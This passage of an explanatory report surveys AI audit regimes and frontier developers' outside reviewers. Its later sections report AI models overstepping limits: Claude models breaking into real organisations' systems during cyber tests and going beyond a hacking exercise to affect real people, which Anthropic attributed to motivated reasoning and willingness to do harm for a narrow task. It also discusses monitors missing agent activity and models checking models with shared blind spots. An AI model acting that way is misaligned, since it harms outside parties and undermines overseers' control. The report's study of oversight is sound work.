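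A buyer also needs to know whether the certifier did its job. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems. This includes watching their auditors at work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as what the auditors must know and how much time they should spend.

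Accreditation makes it less likely that a client has bought a certificate without a proper audit, but it has been slow. In September 2025, 21 months after ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, the first seven certifiers were still completing the process with UKAS, and 12 more were behind them. Accreditation also doesn't change what the certificate covers. Even an excellent auditor from an accredited certifier would still check whether the CV company followed its procedures, and might never run a job application through the tool.

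### What compliance costs

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that the developer of an average high-risk system would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It assumed a system worth about €170,000 in 2025, so the total was 5% to 9% of the system's value.

Those figures now look low. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This number is second-hand, so it warrants caution. It also covers all the extra work of complying, so it is a poor guide to the price of a notified body. The two estimates may not include the same costs, and lawmakers changed the Act considerably after 2021.

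For a small company, the threat of a fine may not outweigh such costs. Most breaches of the high-risk rules carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and small companies face whichever is lower. If the CV company has a turnover of €4 million, the most it can pay is €120,000. If authorities caught one offender in twenty and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €6,000, about a quarter of the lower figure that Mills gives for complying. An order to take the tool off the market would hurt the company much more, as would losing customers who refuse to buy without proper documentation.

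### The dispute over standards

Supporters argue that standards let outsiders check a company's self-assessment. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes EN 18286 as turning legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify. With a standard, an official who visits the CV company can ask for a particular record and see whether it exists, rather than argue about whether the company's testing was adequate. Standards should also lower a notified body's fees, as they did for the small tool in the earlier example.

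The standards are late. The European Parliament and Council accepted that the delays risked "a significant increase in implementation costs" and moved the deadlines for that reason. Companies that tried to comply early had to guess what the standards would require, and some will probably have to redo the work.

Critics also say that industry has too much influence. Writing standards takes years of meetings, and large companies can more easily pay experts to attend than charities or small firms can. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to act on how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Consumers have had some representation through ANEC, which contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements, according to CEN-CENELEC. But taking part doesn't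 guarantee equal influence, and more transparency would help outsiders judge how much ANEC and others achieved.

The objection about fundamental rights is harder to answer. A committee of engineers can define how to compare the rates at which a hiring tool selects women and men, but it has no technical way to decide whether a ratio of 0.8 is fair. If the committee sets a threshold anyway, unelected experts have settled a question that belongs to legislatures and courts. If it leaves the threshold out, each developer sets its own, as with Singapore's testing kit. Using notified bodies instead of self-assessment wouldn't solve this, because they would apply the same standard.

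Standards look most useful for requirements an engineer can test, such as whether a system keeps proper logs or how often it misidentifies a face. In those areas, they could justify giving up some outside checks. For discrimination, somebody with legal authority has to set the limit before a developer or a notified body can properly check a system against it.

### Outside evaluators for general-purpose models

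The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", can show how they meet their obligations by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The European Parliament and Council point out that such codes have limited legal effect and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity.

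Under the code, a developer must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It may do without them if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a comparable model whose risks the developer has already assessed and accepted. It may also do without them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

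The exception for similar models avoids paying for nearly the same test twice. But the developer makes the comparison, and it may miss a new danger for the same reason its own tests would. The exception for a failed search is realistic, given how few organisations can do this work, but the developer has some control over whether the search succeeds, because the fee, access and time it offers affect who applies. The code would be stronger if a failed search delayed the release. Kahn notes that developers must also give external evaluators free access to test their models, which should remove one barrier for small research groups.

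The code also covers internal checks. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, explains that a developer must assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Large banks have a similar arrangement, in which some staff own a risk and others check how they handle it. The developer must give those assigned these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power, and must describe the division of work in its safety framework. If the developer can't find an outside evaluator, its assurance staff may be the only people who can challenge its own tests before release.

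## US laws that require or regulate AI audits

Since 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the seller of a CV-screening tool assess its own product. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, though only from the largest developers. In September, California set rules on who may sell AI audits.

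### What a New York bias audit measures

The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. The auditor can't have helped build or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. A vendor may commission one audit and, within limits, let its customers rely on it.

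The main result is the impact ratio, as in one of Singapore's tests. It is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In an invented example, a tool screens 1,200 applicants. The example includes only Black and white applicants to keep the table short.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
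|---|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 400 | 88 | 22% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 200 | 44 | 22% | 1.00 |
| White men | 400 | 80 | 20% | 0.91 |
| Black women | 200 | 24 | 12% | 0.55 |

The tool selects 112 of 600 women and 124 of 600 men, for a ratio of 0.90. It selects 17% of Black applicants and 21% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.81. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and both ratios are above that level. Only the figures that combine sex and race show that the tool selects Black women about half as often as white women, so the city was right to require them.

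The rule for tools that give scores is weaker. The auditor counts everybody who scores above the median as selected, even if the employer's real cut-off is much higher. In the earlier example, a recruiter reads the top 100 of 2,000 applications. Suppose half the applicants are women, and 480 women and 520 men score above the median. The published ratio would be 0.92. If the top 100 consists of 30 women and 70 men, the ratio for applications the recruiter reads is 0.43, and the law doesn't require anybody to report it.

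Local Law 144 also leaves out age and disability, so an auditor who does only what it requires will not notice that a tool marks down people over fifty. The law sets no minimum ratio either, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.55 and keep using the tool, at least until somebody sues under another law. In terms of the earlier decision rule, the audit may find the fault while the chance of a fix (a) stays low.

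### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

Few employers have published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search for them from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may not have been breaking the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that it needs no audit. It doesn't have to tell the city or explain the decision, and outsiders can't see how much the recruiters rely on the score. The researchers therefore could not tell which employers had ignored the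 law and which ones it didn't cover.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. A published ratio of 0.55 is useful evidence for a rejected applicant's lawyer, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each and every day counts separately, so a year of unlawful use could in theory cost about $546,500 if the city found out about it.

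In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller examined how well New York City was enforcing its law on automated hiring tools. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75% did not reach the department correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

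The small number of complaints isn't surprising, because applicants who get no notice don't know that software rejected them. Price probably doesn't explain the missing audits, since one seller advertises them for $1,950. New York required audits but let employers decide whether the requirement applied to them, and did little to check those decisions.

### Whom the Illinois law covers

Illinois avoided much of this uncertainty by defining coverage with numbers. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits from "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including fine-tuning, and whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost certainly qualify. The CV-screening company doesn't, and neither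 does a hospital that builds a report summariser on one of their models.

The bill passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trump administration as strongly opposed to any state law regulating AI developers, but Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

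The Act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The Act does not cover unfair hiring decisions, however many a model makes.

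### What the auditor has to check

Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it handles risks from its internal use of them. The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these requirements and the section's other duties, such as publishing a report with each new model.

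Suppose a developer promises in its framework that before every release, staff will test whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and that the head of safety will approve the results. The auditor pulls the records for five releases and finds that one approval came two days after the release. In the audit report, the auditor would have to describe this deviation if it is material, explain it and recommend any improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority.

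Even a developer that always ran the test on time could choose a pass mark so lenient that almost any model would meet it. The Act requires developers to describe their thresholds but doesn't say what those thresholds should be. The auditor could criticise the pass mark but might still have to conclude that the developer complied. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has the same limitation. The Illinois audit could even encourage vague promises, because developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, and a framework that promises less is harder to break.

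The audit also does not cover the duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in a different section of the Act. The text limits the audit to the section on frameworks, although some law firm summaries describe it as covering the whole Act.

### Access, independence and publication

The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. This is far better access than most outside testers have had. The developer may still require auditors to read documents on its premises and may restrict their notes. The Act refers to materials, so it isn't clear whether an auditor could demand to run tests on a model.

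The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform there. The Act also doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling some other services to the companies they audit. In Illinois, an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a further reason to be lenient, because the state's attorney general receives the report and can sue the developer over what it reveals.

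Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy while it deploys a model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably obtain it in a lawsuit. But an official who only suspects that a redaction hides unfavorable findings has no obvious way to check. This seems the easiest weakness to fix, since bank examiners already read confidential records without publishing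 them.

A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its risks or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. They are trivial for the largest developers, so the law depends more on publicity and on protecting employees who report violations.

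### An audit without a profession

Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the Act orders an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist". The Act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants wrote the standards of that name for financial statements, and AI safety has no equivalent.

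Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains why few candidates will qualify at first. Financial auditors and compliance consultants may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Researchers often depend on developers for access and computing, as METR did in an investigation of OpenAI's agents, reported by TNW, that ran on free credits from the company. The Act leaves open whether free credits count as a forbidden "financial interest."

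The law requires very few auditors, despite the shortage. As an illustration with invented figures, if ten developers qualify and each audit takes four people ten weeks, the total is 400 weeks of work a year, or about nine full-time people. A thorough audit could take several times as long. An accounting firm could hire or contract a few safety researchers, add them to its own staff and probably meet the Act's requirement within the 18 months between the signing and the first audits. Checking whether a company followed its framework is also closer to ordinary audit work than judging whether a model is safe.

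The objection is more serious when it concerns quality. Without shared standards, two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same developer, and the developer will choose between them. Demand for audits may create an auditing profession, as laws did for company accounts, but the reports could be poor for the first few years. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers run a trial audit before 2028, which would let auditors learn as well.

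### California's two laws

California has begun by regulating AI auditors, leaving most measures that would create demand for audits until later. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, one creating a quality mark for AI assessors and the other a compulsory register.

The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", and procedures for suspending or removing them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free of the client's control. Applicants must submit their proposed methods and benchmarks. As in Illinois, clients may pay the organizations but can't tie the fee to the result.

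No company has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a voluntary framework. The law does give companies one incentive. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Designation could therefore raise B, the value of added trust used in the decision rule, without affecting whether the auditor finds anything.

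From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law, so a hospital that hires a firm to measure how often its AI summariser miscounts polyps probably wouldn't need a registered firm.

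To register, an auditor supplies contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and its operating procedure. Registration requires no exam or minimum experience. The law requires an auditor to assign people who are collectively competent, but a buyer can't assume the state has checked this. The register must carry a statement that listing is not an endorsement.

The conduct rules are more useful. Auditors may not examine their own work or assign anyone who had a material role in the client's relevant work during the previous 12 months. They must tell the client what they did not assess and where they lacked sufficient access. Members of the public and the auditor's staff can report misconduct, and the state can remove offenders. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version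 only forbids them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

Licensed accountants are partly exempt. If they follow their profession's rules, the law treats them as meeting its requirements on independence, reporting and competence, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, and accountants have enforceable ethics rules that most AI assessors lack. But a licence to audit accounts is weak evidence that someone can assess a language model.

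The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate that the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run under an earlier version of the bill. If 100 auditors shared the lower figure, each would pay $50,000, more than the income from 25 New York bias audits at the $1,950 price. The bill later changed a great deal and the state may subsidise the scheme, so fees could be much lower. But a high fee would drive out small specialist firms before large accounting firms.

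### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. In *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026), it said they "put the cart before the horse" by regulating audits before the necessary infrastructure exists. In its letter to McNerney, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), it said that California has no general requirement for private companies to have their AI audited, and hasn't decided which uses would need an audit or what the audit should examine. The association thinks legislators should settle those questions before the state starts approving auditors.

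It also objects that the law requires no minimum experience, record of comparable work, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an applicant's methods, so a state designation could lend credibility to weak firms. It favours having California rely on international standards and accreditation instead. It also warns that the clause about lawsuits may push companies into buying "voluntary" audits to protect themselves.

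The point about qualifications is good, although the state agency can write stricter criteria than the law requires. The point about timing is weaker, because Illinois will need competent auditors in 2028 whatever California does, and an agency that waits for mature standards may wait a long time, as the EU found. The association would instead have companies run their own risk programmes and impact assessments. These can be valuable, but its members include many of the companies that would otherwise pay for audits. The members also disagree. The association lists OpenAI as a member, but OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

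Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected, and that safety audits work best with defined expectations. The center's review, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A register may help officials and buyers find out which methods assessors use, but it can't make those tests reliable.

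DLA Piper reports that a Virginia law, which it cites as SB 384, directs officials to evaluate whether a system of independent verification organisations is feasible and what effect it would have. The House version was HB 797. In Congress, a Republican and a Democrat have released draft legislation under which the federal government would license such organisations and large frontier developers would have to hire them. Under the Illinois law, the state can designate a federal law with equivalent requirements, including independent audits, and a developer that follows the federal law can then count as complying with the Illinois one.

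### Britain starts with individuals

The British government considered similar options in its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance but ranked them differently. It decided to start with professional certification, which shows that an individual has the necessary knowledge and skills. It thought it was too early to accredit assurance firms, because an accreditation body needs settled standards to assess a firm against, and AI assurance has few.

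The government planned to bring professional bodies and standards organisations together in a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills assessors need, and guidance on the information clients should give assessors. It also set aside £11 million for research into new methods of assurance.

Certifying individuals first has practical advantages. An exam can test whether a candidate knows how to choose a sample, calculate an impact ratio or recognise that test data has leaked into the training data, even if experts still disagree about how to assess a whole system. Certified people can move between firms, and a small firm can show its competence without an expensive accreditation. Developers can also employ them. If the CV-screening company had a certified assessor on staff, it would probably release fewer faults, which would lower p and therefore the value of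 an outside audit.

Certification does much less to protect independence. Boeing's representatives were qualified engineers, and many still felt undue pressure. A code of ethics gives employees something to cite when a manager wants a finding softened, but a voluntary code has no force unless the profession can expel members and employers care about expulsion. Accountancy has controls on both individuals and firms. Singapore has started by accrediting firms rather than certifying individuals, and in a few years the two countries' results may show which order works better.

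### A clearinghouse and a commercial standard

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation in Washington, has proposed a clearinghouse that would pay evaluators and assign them to AI developers, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Of the schemes considered here, this one is the most similar to Gujarat's reform.

That reform also relied on repeat measurements, and a clearinghouse would need some version of them. It would also need the power to make developers accept the evaluator it assigns and open their systems. If participation is voluntary, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can leave. If a few large developers fund the clearinghouse through voluntary donations, it depends on them much as an evaluator does today. A compulsory levy would be safer, but it would need legislation.

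A commercial option is available sooner. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, are promoting assurance based on AIUC-1. AIUC-1 is AIUC's own standard for agents and covers subjects such as security, reliability and data protection. Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

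Retesting matters because agents change often. Suppose an update introduces a fault at a random point in the year, and each test has a 40% chance of catching it. The fault would go undetected for an average of two years with annual tests, but six months with quarterly tests. These figures assume that each test has an independent chance of catching the fault. If the testers run the same prompts every time, a fault missed in the first round will probably be missed in later rounds too, and the client will gain little from paying for the repeat tests.

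Both sponsors gain if more companies buy, since AICPA's members sell audits and AIUC profits from the standard and the insurance. But an insurer also has a reason to want honest tests, because it loses money when a certified agent fails. A certifier that earns the same fee whatever happens later has a weaker incentive. The insurer's incentive is still limited to losses that the policy covers. A job applicant whom an agent wrongly rejects may never make a claim, in which case neither the insurer nor the client would pay for the mistake.

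### Effects on cost, competence and independence

Each of these measures helps most with one problem and does little for the others. The judgments below are rough, because only New York's law has been in force long enough to produce results.

| Measure | Cost of an assessment | Assessor's competence | Assessor's independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's bias audit | Low, because the test is narrow | No qualification needed | Bars financial interests; client chooses |
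| Illinois's SB 315 | High, but small beside the developers' revenue | Must have experience with safety experts; no licence | Bars fees tied to results; client chooses |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Fees may raise it | Depends on the criteria for designation | Bars auditing one's own work; client chooses |
| British certification | Training adds to it at first; more supply may lower it | Largest improvement | Small improvement |
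| Clearinghouse | Adds administration | Improves if it selects for skill | Largest improvement |
| AICPA and AIUC | Quarterly tests add to it; a shared method saves some | Some improvement | Little, since the sponsors gain from sales |

Legislators give auditor independence the least attention. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still reward a friendly auditor by hiring it again. Neither state requires developers to change auditors after a few years, and Gujarat's experience suggests that even that requirement would not be enough.

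Random assignment works only if most of the assessors on the list are competent, because a client can't replace an incompetent one. For hiring tools and similar applications, it therefore makes sense to introduce certification before random assignment. There are so few frontier developers that a clearinghouse could start with a handful of teams and handpick one for each job, though it would have fewer options for replacing a team that had grown too close to a developer.

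## Frontier developers and their outside reviewers

Illinois's first audits of frontier developers are due in 2028. Until then, outside review of these companies in the US depends mostly on what they agree to. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight.

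### Four layers on one page

The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models don't break into other systems.
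2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

A large bank has much the same structure, except that government examiners can also demand its records. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, though according to its text, the measures may eventually become law.

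Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls the one-page terms deliberately light-touch. As reported, they don't define an independent auditor or specify what the auditor may see, how often audits must happen, or whether anybody outside the company will read the results. They also set no standard for deciding that a control works. A company could apparently satisfy the third layer by paying a friendly consultancy to read its policies for a week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

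### Building the second layer

The internal team in the second layer is an internal audit function, which a company can set up in several ways. Its own employees would know the systems and could follow a problem for months, but their careers depend on the company. An outside firm on contract has less to fear from managers but would have to learn more about the systems. Because the company's risks are so varied, the best compromise is probably a small permanent team that hires specialists when it needs them, for instance in biological weapons.

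Who the auditors report to matters at least as much as who employs them. If they report to the head of research, they will struggle to provide what bank regulators call "effective challenge", so they should report to the board committee. They also need to see unreleased models and security arrangements, although every extra person with that access makes a leak slightly more likely. Annual audits are too infrequent for a company that releases several models a year, so the team could instead audit whenever staff start using a new model internally.

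Suppose a company's policy says that software monitors everything its AI agents do on internal systems. An auditor who samples the monitor's records will find no gaps, because those records leave out whatever the monitor missed. If the auditor instead picks 200 agent runs from the computing logs and finds that the monitor missed six, it may be missing 3% of the activity. The auditor can then look for a common cause.

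### What companies found in their own models

Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Embedded assurance is supposed to work this way, with staff finding a problem before release and managers giving up a launch because of it. Outsiders can't tell how close the decision was, or whether OpenAI had released earlier models with similar results.

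Managers at the same company had reacted differently before. Basu recounts a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In the decision rule's terms, insiders detected a problem both times, but the chance of a fix (a) depended on who received the warning.

Between January and July 2026, Anthropic ran cybersecurity tests in an environment that an evaluation partner had built. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In four cases a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems, and Anthropic's staff missed the problem for months.

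Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company found the incidents. Staff first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which they believed Claude could have reached the internet. The agents found three incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

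METR hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts when the fourth case surfaced, but Anthropic might not have noticed the gap if it hadn't had to prepare them for an outside reviewer. The large scan is reassuring, but a Claude model did its second stage and could share blind spots with the models it was checking.

Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). So it knew about these tendencies but still relied on a test environment whose isolation had failed.

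A third lapse appears in the company's 186-page August 2026 Risk Report on the dangers from its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that a gap in the company's classifiers, the filters for dangerous requests, had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

Outside testers can also cause trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. A complete estimate of the cost of external assessment (C) should include accidents like these.

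### How much METR may see

METR, a non-profit, has reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times, starting in 2025 with a pilot report on sabotage by AI models. METR's access and Anthropic's control over what METR publishes have both varied a good deal.

| Arrangement | What METR can see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | The internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto the review or redact any of it; did neither |
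| Assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data, a private version of the Risk Report and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public; redacted most of the key evidence |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October 2026 | Internal tools, with company laptops and office space | No veto; can redact only certain categories |

The embedded team has six people, with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It can redact customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, among other things, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з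 доступом на рівні співробітників*. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic can end it, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the pledge. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the accord. Mowshowitz concedes that they may, and the accord is vague enough for both views to be right.

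### Low risk, weak evidence

METR has tended to agree with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the case for them. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

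METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence available since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. A reviewer who checked only Anthropic's reasoning would have rejected a conclusion that was probably correct.

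The next Risk Report, in August, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to its contents list, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One section is Claude's own review of the assessment, which is a strange choice because the report assesses Anthropic's own models.

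Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they saw only the internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

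If a reviewer agrees that the risk is low because the safeguards are good, that conclusion may hold for the next model. If the reviewer agrees because the model's abilities are weak, a more capable model could make the conclusion wrong within months.

### Measuring the pace of research

On 5 November METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to test the unreleased models and weren't given the chance.

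Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A rate as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR fitted one rate of growth to the period before October 2025 and another to the period since. In its main analysis, the second rate was 1.9 times the first, as if the index had been rising by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted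 the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data on unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and then continued at its old rate. That argument was still possible from public models alone. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's assessment is more convincing because the team changed its mind after seeing the evidence.

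METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that guess was. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave that figure little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run.

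### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as two conditions. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause.

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR could read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that it gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but also said the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been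 more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2. But nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so the sentence implied a precision that the company didn't have. It also left out the company's own doubt, which readers most needed to know. Factories in Gujarat had a similar reason to report pollution just under the limit, although one number is far weaker evidence than hundreds of suspicious readings.

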